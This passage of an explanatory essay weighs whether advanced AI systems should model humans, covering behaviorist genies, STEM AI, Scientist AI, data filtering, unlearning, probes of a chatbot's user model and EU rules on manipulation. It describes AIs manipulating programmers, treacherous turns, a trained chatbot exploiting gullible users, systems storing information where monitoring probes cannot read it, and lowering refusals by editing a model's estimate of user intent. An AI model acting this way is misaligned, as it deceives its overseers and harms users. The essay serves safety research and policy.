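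How much this matters depends on what people want the AI to do. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI is to optimise the whole future without correction, its values must be almost exactly right. An AI that follows instructions mainly has to recognise dangerous options and reject them. He imagines one AI motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is as safe as the first if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Image classifiers are a partial precedent. They must recognise cats somewhat differently from people, because some altered pictures fool them but would not fool a person. They still classify most new photographs correctly.

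The comparison to a classifier has limits, because a classifier has no reason to hide how it will behave later, and one wrong answer about a cat does little harm. Carlsmith is very worried about AIs that behave well in training in order to mislead people. An AI pursuing a long-term goal may also look for ways around its constraints, such as a route to power that doesn't involve lying, which even a perfectly human concept of honesty would not prevent. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with alien motivations, and hopes that less powerful AIs can help researchers find an alternative.

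Carlsmith's argument lowers the standard a human model has to meet, but an AI still needs such a model. To follow instructions safely, it must understand what people mean and what they would count as dishonest. This requires much less than a complete account of human values or a detailed profile of the person giving the instructions.

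## Proposals for AI confined to science and engineering

Although an AI has to understand what people mean to follow their instructions, it may need to know very little about them to design better transistors. Several researchers have therefore considered building an AI that is very good at science and engineering but, by design, understands minds poorly.

### The behaviorist genie

A behaviorist genie is a task-based AI that is allowed to model minds only in an approved, simple way. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for a task-based AI, and "behaviorist" alludes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and a period when scientists avoided talking about people's mental lives. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, such an AI could still understand matter well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

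The restriction covers more than human minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* connects it with four dangers: mindcrime, the manipulation of programmers, the rapid self-improvement that an AI's detailed model of itself could allow, and the influence of a distant, hostile superintelligence that the AI might model. Such a superintelligence could influence the AI much as the beings in Christiano's argument about the universal prior influence a predictor.

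Arbital describes two families of design. In one, the AI may be able to rewrite itself. It would notice whenever a problem was about to involve modelling a mind, and switch to an approved type of model. This design might need several components that nobody has built:

- a nonperson predicate that can screen every hypothesis the AI considers, and another that can screen all its subprograms and every change it might make to itself
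- an approved class of human models that are certainly not conscious, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human
- a way to tell when the AI is modelling a distant civilisation
- a way to keep these restrictions in place when the AI changes itself

Human models are hard to recognise because they include models of anything that people have partly affected. For example, the wear on a staircase depends on where people walk. Distant civilisations should be easier to exclude from the AI's models, because no aliens are visible and ignoring them shouldn't distort its other beliefs. As an exception, the AI might be allowed a more detailed model of its programmers' intentions, but not one good enough to manipulate them.

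In the other family of proposals, the AI runs a known algorithm and cannot improve itself. Its developers would give it little ability to model people, and human monitors would approve each new subject before the AI could think about it. They could permanently rule out the subject of manipulating programmers. They would also have to stop the AI from building a separate program that modelled people. Arbital warns that this takes constant vigilance, especially if the AI asks to model people in some new area once a second. If each of those 86,400 daily requests took five minutes to check, the monitoring would occupy 900 people working eight-hour shifts.

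The genie would still need most of the other safety measures that researchers want for a task-based AI, and the restriction would rule out some obvious ways of teaching it what its commands mean. Even so, Arbital describes the restriction as one of the few that might make an AI safer without making it useless.

Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the Arbital page. He thought the idea was so unlikely to matter that researchers should leave it until they had run out of urgent things to think about. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought this would happen only if the world, or a group in charge of it, were very well coordinated and every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed.

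He also doubted that the restriction would help much. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. He thought that such a problem would be a sign of a deeper one, which would cause trouble in some other way. Garrabrant's later argument about oversight may answer this doubt, since developers without the tools to distinguish help from manipulation could still oversee an AI that stayed away from people. It does not answer Christiano's point about efficacy, which depends on what an AI can achieve without a human model.

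### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, described a version of the idea for modern machine learning in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting its internal workings to ensure that it never reasoned about anything outside this sandbox. Hubinger cited Kumar and Garrabrant's essay and expected that such a model would be much less able to trick people.

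He judged each of the 11 proposals by four tests. One is outer alignment, which a proposal passes if people would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. STEM AI probably fails this test. The best possible solver of scientific problems would have reason to pursue other goals that helped it solve them, such as acquiring resources, and these could bring it into conflict with people.

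Inner alignment is the question of whether training would produce a model that pursues the intended objective. For STEM AI, Hubinger hoped that inspection could keep the model's reasoning inside the sandbox and so prevent the conflict. But a model that reasons only about its sandbox might still build other models that reason about the world outside. For instance, it might write a learning program to solve a hard class of equations, and that program might start to model the computer it runs on and the people who maintain it.

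Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent any part of the model from searching for ways to achieve a goal. Or they could ensure that any such search was myopic, meaning that it scored outputs by a fixed standard without counting their later consequences. He thought that modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become an agent itself, so either remedy would be easier without human models.

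A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. In 2020, Hubinger could point to progress in proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold, but he did not know whether the same methods would keep up with language models on hard problems.

A proposal is performance competitive if the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. A STEM AI could not run a company or teach a class. However, Hubinger thought that work on proteins or nanotechnology might bring larger economic benefits than any other use of AI and cure major diseases. It could also give its developers enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

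His most serious criticism is that a STEM AI could not help with alignment research, which every other proposal on his list could at least in principle do. Its safety depends on never thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AI with them. It might even make matters worse, for example by designing much faster computer chips that would make it easier for everyone to build advanced AI without making it easier to build safely.

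Hubinger suggested that developers might reduce this problem by focusing on technology that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He was unsure whether this would work. Whole-brain emulation would also bring human models back, since an emulation is about as detailed a model of a person as anyone could make.

### Garrabrant's three conditions

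In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant divided the case for STEM AI into three claims: developers may be able to build a general AI that only solves physics problems, this may be safer, and such an AI may be enough to save the world. He thought the chance that all three were true was still high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Within days, Yudkowsky commented on a draft by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that he similarly wanted an AI that was superhuman at engineering but worse than humans at modelling and manipulating people, "if such a thing is at all possible". Cotra agreed that such an AI could be very valuable if people used it to reduce the danger from other AI projects.

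Shah was a little more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each claim, but they disagreed mainly about the alternative, amplification. Suppose they both gave a 30% chance of building STEM AI, a 60% chance that it would be safer, and a 10% chance that it would be enough. If these are independent, the plan has about a 2% chance of success. Someone who gives amplification a 50% chance will see little reason to work on STEM AI, while someone who gives amplification 2% as well will want people to study both. Shah was close to the first position and Garrabrant to the second.

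A system that never encounters people is not necessarily safe. A program that learns Go has a perfect measure of success, because the rules determine who wins and nobody can manipulate the result. But in his comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky said that such a measure solves only some of the problems. Depending on the training method, a very intense search for a better Go player might produce an excellent player and nothing more, or it might produce something with goals of its own that kept getting smarter and became deadly.

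The claim that such an AI would be enough was the hardest to illustrate. When a listener asked for a plausible story, Garrabrant said he had no good one that fit real physics. He could only describe an imaginary universe in which solving one computing problem unlocks unlimited computing power. People could use that power to run an enormous tree of human experts consulting one another, which is the ideal that amplification tries to approximate. Another listener thought someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have found a way to shape the world's future. Others replied that it was hard to see how that person could do so without terrible destruction, and that whoever was in charge would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

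### What a much more capable system could learn

Shah thought STEM AI might be the less risky approach for systems somewhat smarter than people, but he was much more afraid of it for systems far beyond that. The argument for its safety is that it cannot carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can act against its operators, because planning one requires a model of them. But if a very capable system has goals, it may seek more resources to pursue them, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about people very quickly, then turn on its operators. Shah said that with amplification, developers could at least hope that the AI was really trying to help.

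The strength of the objection depends partly on how much access the system has to information about people. A theorem prover on an isolated computer has little such information to learn from, however capable it is. A system that designs brain scanners would have many more opportunities to learn about people, because it needs laboratory data and someone to build and test its designs. Constant inspection might detect when it started to model people, but only if the inspectors could act faster than it learned.

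Garrabrant answered that he did not want to rely on such a system forever. His deliberately silly example was an AI that turned Jupiter into a supercomputer and invented scanning technology, so that people could run the tree of experts directly. He accepted that this would only postpone the problem of getting human values into the future, and Shah had no objection to postponing it. Neither could say how much smarter than people an AI would have to be for a project that ambitious, or whether it would still be safe at that level. The plan works only if an AI becomes useful enough before it can learn about people on its own.

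### The record of narrow and general systems

The oldest evidence that an AI can excel without a human model comes from narrow systems. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, learned from biological data to predict the shapes of proteins. Shah cited it as an example of superhuman science without human models. But AlphaFold does only one job, and Garrabrant was asking about a system that could reason well across science.

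Specialised systems also led in mathematics for a time. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), even these systems combined search methods with a language model already trained on text. A year later, an experimental general-purpose language model from OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had done very little work on it specific to the contest, and that the same training system had produced the company's general AI agent.

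Specialised systems remained competitive through 2025. BNT's *Нов математически ИИ впечатлява с резултати, по-високи от човешките* describes an open Chinese mathematics model that scored 118 out of 120 on a North American advanced mathematics competition, well above the best human results. That November, the company Harmonic announced that its Aristotle model had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that Aristotle solved the easier of two versions, in about six hours. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 looked worse at the time, because its supposed solutions to ten other Erdős problems turned out to be existing work it had found online.

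General models then moved far ahead. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to prove that some arrangements do much better than those based on a square grid, which mathematicians had long believed were close to the best possible. OpenAI (2026) described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results on ten more problems from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing at the company's published rates.

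In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The company set about 10,000 agents to work on it using a new internal model (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts at once. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that they came from a single frontier model, presumably the same one, which had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, working with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

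This record supports Christiano's prediction about efficacy. The best AI systems for mathematics are versions of the models that companies develop for writing, programming and conversation, so a company that gave up general models would also lose its best scientific tools.

The record does not show that the models needed to know about people to prove theorems. A general model learns from human text that includes gossip, advertising and advice as well as mathematics, but it may have needed only the mathematics. Much of the skill may also have come from practice on problems with checkable answers. Testing this would require training a model of similar size on text with most information about people filtered out. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold show that a narrow system can work without a human model, but it is still unknown whether a general scientific reasoner can.

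### Checking the results

The proofs also bear on the concern that a system with a human model can fool its reviewers. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long, and no human fully understands it, but nobody had to judge whether it looked convincing. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent experts certified it within a day. Lean's check does not depend on opinions that Claude could exploit, so it works as an independent audit however much Claude knows about people. In mathematics, developers can therefore get much of the benefit of the audit without removing the human model.

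People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thought the Lean version did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Even so, the computer had not checked the proof given in the paper.

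Outside mathematics, tests are slower and less conclusive. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A program can score thousands of candidate proofs in the time it takes to grow one batch of cells. Mathematical results may also take time to become useful. OpenAI's October release included a theoretically faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing, but according to a summary cited by thezvi, nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice.

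Observers disagree about how far this ability will spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that it will not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If Yudkowsky is right, a STEM AI could do much valuable engineering, but it would also be well suited to making advanced AI easier to build without making it safer, as Hubinger feared.

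### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a different restriction. Their Scientist AI may know as much about people as about anything else, but it has no goals and does not imitate or try to please anyone. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and a second part answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can explain how agents such as humans behave without being an agent itself.

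A Scientist AI is meant mainly to help scientists with their research, check the actions that AI agents propose and block the dangerous ones, and help researchers build smarter AI more safely. The last use avoids Hubinger's main objection to STEM AI, because a Scientist AI is allowed to reason about people and about how to align AI with them.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build the system. In July 2026, its researchers published a mathematical argument for the design's safety. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), developers would teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". Suppose a city's officials announce that a new tunnel is safe. They would announce this 90% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were not. A system that imitated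 the officials would say the tunnel was safe, while one that started with even odds and treated the announcement as something to explain would put the chance that it was safe at 60%.

Training also never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its answers, so the system has no incentive to choose predictions for their effect on people's behaviour. LawZero's researchers argue that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. Separate code carries out any actions the system needs, such as searching for information, and a guardrail withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high.

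These features address the risk that the AI will manipulate people on its own initiative, but not other concerns about human models. Someone could ask an honest Scientist AI which message was most likely to get a transit plan approved, and then send the official the pitch with the false deadline. Preventing this would depend on the guardrail. An AI that explained human behaviour in enough detail might also run models that were conscious, even if it had no goals.

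A predictor may also contain a planner. Hubinger raised this problem about microscope AI, a proposal to train a model only to make predictions and then extract what it has learned. A Scientist AI that explains people's choices may have the same problem. LawZero would reply that internal planning is harmless if training gives the system no incentive to bring about particular results, but that depends on whether the conditions in its argument hold for a real neural network.

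As of November 2026, the system was still under construction. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026, Canada promised the project another 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The project may need much more money. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

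## Keeping knowledge of people out of general-purpose systems

LawZero lets its system learn about people but tries to leave out the goals. A developer could instead build an ordinary general-purpose model and try to keep some knowledge of people out of it. In 2021, Paul Christiano considered a version of this as a way to get honest answers and decided it probably wasn't a good one.

### Hiding facts from the system

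Christiano wanted to steer systems away from the instrumental policy of predicting the judge, which can reuse any human model the system already has. He accepted that perfectly hiding information about people from a system would completely prevent this reuse, because the system would have no human model to draw on.

Christiano expected some information about people to leak in practice. Anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. For example, a system that has seen an underground railway map could infer that passengers care more about the order of the stations than about the distances between them. The system can use all such clues to predict the judge, but they may do little to help it answer honestly, so training might produce something between the two. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but he would have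 been uncomfortable relying on that.

Hiding knowledge of people does not block a second route, in which the system learns to translate its own picture of the world into the picture a person would form, and then answers from that. The system would have to know how people see the world, but it could work this out from the training questions and their approved answers. In the imaginary vault with the diamond, it could learn from thousands of approved answers that people's beliefs depend on what the camera shows.

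Christiano also objected more broadly that hiding facts about people is "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on an attacker not knowing how something works. Here the attacker is a learning system that becomes more capable with each generation. He had more hope for making the training process too complex to predict by having other AI systems take part in it, because the complexity could then grow along with the system in training. He compared this to keeping a cryptographic key secret, as opposed to hiding how the cipher works. Developers can't replace the facts about human psychology once a system has worked them out, as they could replace an exposed key.

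Even so, hiding information defeats Christiano's specific arguments for expecting dishonest answers, and he could imagine returning to this approach if others failed.

Developers would also need a way to check that the hiding had worked. A comment under Christiano's post describes a game between the system and an adversary, a second program that tries to extract the hidden facts from the system's internal states. Training rewards the system when the adversary fails. Suppose the hidden fact is which of two page layouts an examiner prefers. Developers could repeat the training with many examiners, and if the adversary never does better than chance, the system's internal states don't reveal the preference.

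They can't repeat the training in worlds where people in general are different. If they ask the adversary whether passengers dislike long walks between platforms, it may answer correctly from its own knowledge, and the answer would then be no evidence about the system. They could limit how much the adversary can learn, but then the system might store the information in a form too obscure for a weak adversary to find.

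### Training worlds without people

Keeping knowledge of people out of a system would be easier if its training data contained little about them. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggested encouraging research on training in program-generated virtual worlds. Even these worlds contain some information about people. If the program puts stairs in its buildings, a system exploring them can learn what step height suits human legs, though it would learn nothing about flattery or impatience.

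David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go programs, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without depending on large human-made datasets. His reasons have little to do with safety. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. He is following the example of AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. He had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026).

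Whether such a system develops a human model depends on where it gets its experience. The game of Go contains no people, but the agents Silver has in mind would adapt to their surroundings over months or years. If those surroundings include customers or managers, the agents will learn about them by trial and error, which is how the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to single out exploitable users.

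Other researchers have tried giving language models abstract data before any text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trains models on patterns from cellular automata, which are programs like the Game of Life. The idea is that such patterns could replace some of the text if a model benefits mainly from exposure to structure and less from what the words mean. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that data from simple algorithms can give models abilities that ordinary text does not. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) uses artificial grammars, cellular automata, music and protein sequences. Protein sequences probably contain the least information about people of these four, but music contains a good deal about human tastes.

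The models in these experiments train first on abstract data and then on human language, so they end up with the same sort of knowledge of people as other language models. The same caution applies to "zero data" methods, in which a model generates its own problems and learns from solving them. If the model has already learned from human writing, further training without human data does not remove that knowledge.

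### Filtering and unlearning

Developers who need human text could delete the parts they don't want a model to learn from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and varied how much of this biology they removed from the data. They then tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions on closely related topics.

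The filter first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strictest version deleted the rest, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

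The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that didn't list possible answers, and their general abilities showed no loss. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps.

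Removing knowledge from a finished model is called unlearning. Circuit breaking, the strongest unlearning method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, trains a model to scramble its internal activity whenever a forbidden subject comes up. It matched filtering on ordinary questions, but its effect soon wore off when they trained the model further on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. This fits earlier evidence that training a finished model often adds only a thin wrapper around abilities that are still there.

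Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, and this weakness would matter more for knowledge of people than for dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could still use the passage. Someone who wants dangerous biology has to find that passage first, whereas a chatbot's user supplies information about herself with every message. A filter might remove text about impatient officials from the training data, but it could not stop the model from inferring from an official's messages that she is impatient.

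A larger company, China's Moonshot, has since tried filtering out material on a more practical skill. It found that material on cyberattacks had got into both the text and the practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed this material from both but kept general programming material. The released model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The released model still beat its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

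A likely reason for the small drop is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find a mistake in a program has done part of the work of exploiting it. By contrast, being good at school biology doesn't let anyone deduce the facts that O'Brien and colleagues removed, such as what a particular laboratory found when it altered a virus.

### Why people are harder to remove than pathogens

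O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Some knowledge of people is like this. For example, a model might learn the results of experiments on cognitive biases from a limited number of textbooks and articles, which a filter could remove. But novels, emails, reviews and arguments about football all show what people want and how they react, as do the comments and error messages in many computer programs.

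Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, and a filter catches 99% of those on a forbidden subject without deleting anything else. If 1% of the documents are about pathogens, the filter misses 100,000, or about one in 10,000 of the documents that remain. If 90% of the documents reveal something about how people think, the filter deletes 891 million, or 89% of the dataset, and still misses nine million, or about one in twelve of the documents that remain.

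A less ambitious option is to delete only manuals on persuasion and manipulation. The experiments on political persuasion suggest that much of a model's ability to persuade would remain, because the chatbots in those experiments gained most of their influence by making many factual claims, and a model can do that without any psychology texts in its training data.

Deleting descriptions of bad behaviour from training data may also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. The researchers who ran those studies suspected that a model has to understand such behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise facts. Manipulation looks more like a tendency, so a model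 that had never read about emotional blackmail might be less likely to recognise it in a message it was about to send.

Another option is to look for knowledge of people inside a trained model and damage only that. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parameters that matter most for theory of mind. Their test stories work like the Sally–Anne task. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside.

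They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would affect the model's answers on such stories. They then replaced the most sensitive parameters with an average value, except those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text. Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion, made the answers clearly worse. The average score of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 61% to 51%, while its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

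Altering the models damaged more than their theory of mind. They also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most scored lower on a broad exam covering 57 subjects. In the story tests, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 55% to 25% on stories like Sam's, and from 92.5% to 65% on control stories, where someone has told the character what is in the bag and she has no false belief. A model that had lost only the ability to track false beliefs should have kept its score on the control stories.

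Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how most of these models track word order. The sensitive parameters affect how strongly each word attends to others at different distances. A model needs this for following who knows what in a story, but also for processing nearly any other text. In Jamba, which handles word order differently, the same procedure found no such parameters, and the average score rose from 62% to 63%.

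The study shows that a tiny set of parameters can appear to store a model's knowledge of minds but actually serve more general functions. It doesn't prove that theory of mind is inseparable from language. It tested one way of choosing parameters, mostly on small models, and Jamba's result suggests that whether the two can be separated depends on the model's design.

### Reading a chatbot's model of its user

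If developers can't easily remove the knowledge, they could at least try to see when a system is using it. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a display that shows users what a chatbot appears to have inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They worked with a version of Llama 2 and described the display in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

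They used linear probes, which are very simple programs that read a model's internal activity. At a given layer, that activity is a list $x$ of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x).$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probes, Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users, such as an elderly woman or a man with a college education. The probes picked the right category 94–98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

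They could also change what the chatbot had inferred by adding a multiple of a suitable list of numbers to its internal activity. When they shifted the inference in opposite directions for the same question, another AI could match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for at least 93% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its inference about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

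Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six messages, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations it was more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). Many participants used the controls to see what the chatbot would have told someone else. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he lowered his socioeconomic status on the dashboard. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

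The probes' high accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess the same attributes from short runs of characters or words in the conversations, without using the chatbot's internal activity. It was right 92–98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The invented users had been written to reveal their attributes, so a probe could succeed just by picking up their wording. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot has a model of its user. The Hawaii answer and others like it are better evidence because the question stayed the same and only the chatbot's internal activity changed.

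In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use real conversations instead of invented users. They ask a language model multiple-choice questions about the person in the conversation, such as whether her income is low, middle or high. They count whatever the model believes as the correct answer, even if it is wrong about her. They then compress the model's internal activity during the conversation into 128 numbers and feed these into a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers must then contain most of what the model believes about the user on those questions.

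Probes trained on explicit statements about the user did very badly on natural conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 0.99 out of 1 when the user had stated the attribute and 0.43 when the model had to infer it. Probes that used the 128 numbers scored 0.67 on the inferred attributes. Anyone who tests a probe only on obvious cases may therefore badly overestimate how well it will work in use.

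Editing the 128 numbers also changed the model's beliefs more reliably than editing its full internal activity in the usual way. It switched Llama to the intended answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the usual method and 13% for random changes.

### Whether probes could enforce a ban

A company that wanted to stop a system from modelling people could run such probes constantly and interrupt the system whenever they detected it doing so. This might suit a STEM AI, which should have no reason to form a view of anyone's income or mood, but a general-purpose assistant would be interrupted in almost every conversation. Garg's result suggests why. If short runs of characters or words can reveal a user's education, an assistant has to read that information to answer her messages.

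Instead of interrupting the system, the company could reset its beliefs about the user to some neutral value. The obvious choice, the average user, isn't neutral. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user in their three models was male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned, although the models were confident only about the good intentions. After a reset to this average, the system would still have a user model, but it would be the same for everyone, and the many people it doesn't fit would get worse answers.

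Keeping knowledge of people out of a system could also weaken its safeguards. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama a set of harmful requests, 98% of which it normally refused. When they changed its estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign, without changing the requests, it refused only 62%. The model's refusals thus depend partly on its estimate of the user's intent, and a ban on forming such estimates would remove that protection.

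The probes also detect only the attributes researchers choose to look for. Holmov and colleagues chose 13 in advance, including political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI. None of these probes would have caught the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit users whose favourite colour was red. A company could add a probe for favourite colours once it knew about the problem, but a system trained to please its users could learn to use some other harmless fact instead.

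A system might also learn to evade the probes. If developers train it so that the probes detect nothing, they face the same adversarial problem as in the comment on Christiano's post, and the system may end up storing the information where the probes can't read it. Using the probes only for inspection, and never as a training target, would lower this risk. The probes would then measure what the system stores but could not enforce any limit on it by themselves.

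Controls like those on Chen and colleagues' dashboard could still help with the independent audit. Participants changed their gender on the dashboard, asked the chatbot the same question and compared the answers. Reviewers of a transit plan could similarly have the system write its report twice, once with the reader set as an engineer and once as someone who left school early, then check whether both versions mention that the tunnel might flood. If only the engineer's version does, the system is fitting its account of the risks to the reader.

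The comparison would not perfectly isolate the effect of one belief. When Holmov and colleagues changed one of Llama's beliefs about a user, each of its other beliefs also changed 37% of the time, on average. A reviewer who found the flood warning missing might not know which belief had caused the system to leave it out, but she would know to ask about the tunnel.

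## Laws and company rules on manipulation and profiling

Even if developers can't remove a system's knowledge of people or reliably detect when the system uses it, they can still restrict what the system does with it. Lawmakers have mostly taken the same approach. A rule could limit what a system learns about people in general, what it infers about one person, or what it does with that inference. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, forbids a few kinds of inference and otherwise focuses on use. It doesn't limit what systems learn about people in general.

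### Manipulation and exploitation

*Article 5* of the Act lists the practices it bans. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and breaking one can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator, divides the ban on harmful manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

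- someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Under the legal text, the technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

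The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The report also concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters for systems like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to exploit some users although its training rewarded only good ratings. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so the word "purposefully" should not exempt such a system.

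The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, whereas they hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. If a chatbot invents a deadline to sell a million people a €5 subscription they don't want, each person loses little, but together they lose €5 million. The Act includes harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the total counts, but a company could reply that no one suffered significant harm.

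A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. This comes closer to restricting a human model, because a system usually has to detect a weakness before exploiting it. However, the list of vulnerabilities is short. Williams and colleagues described their exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the list includes neither trait.

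### Forbidden inferences

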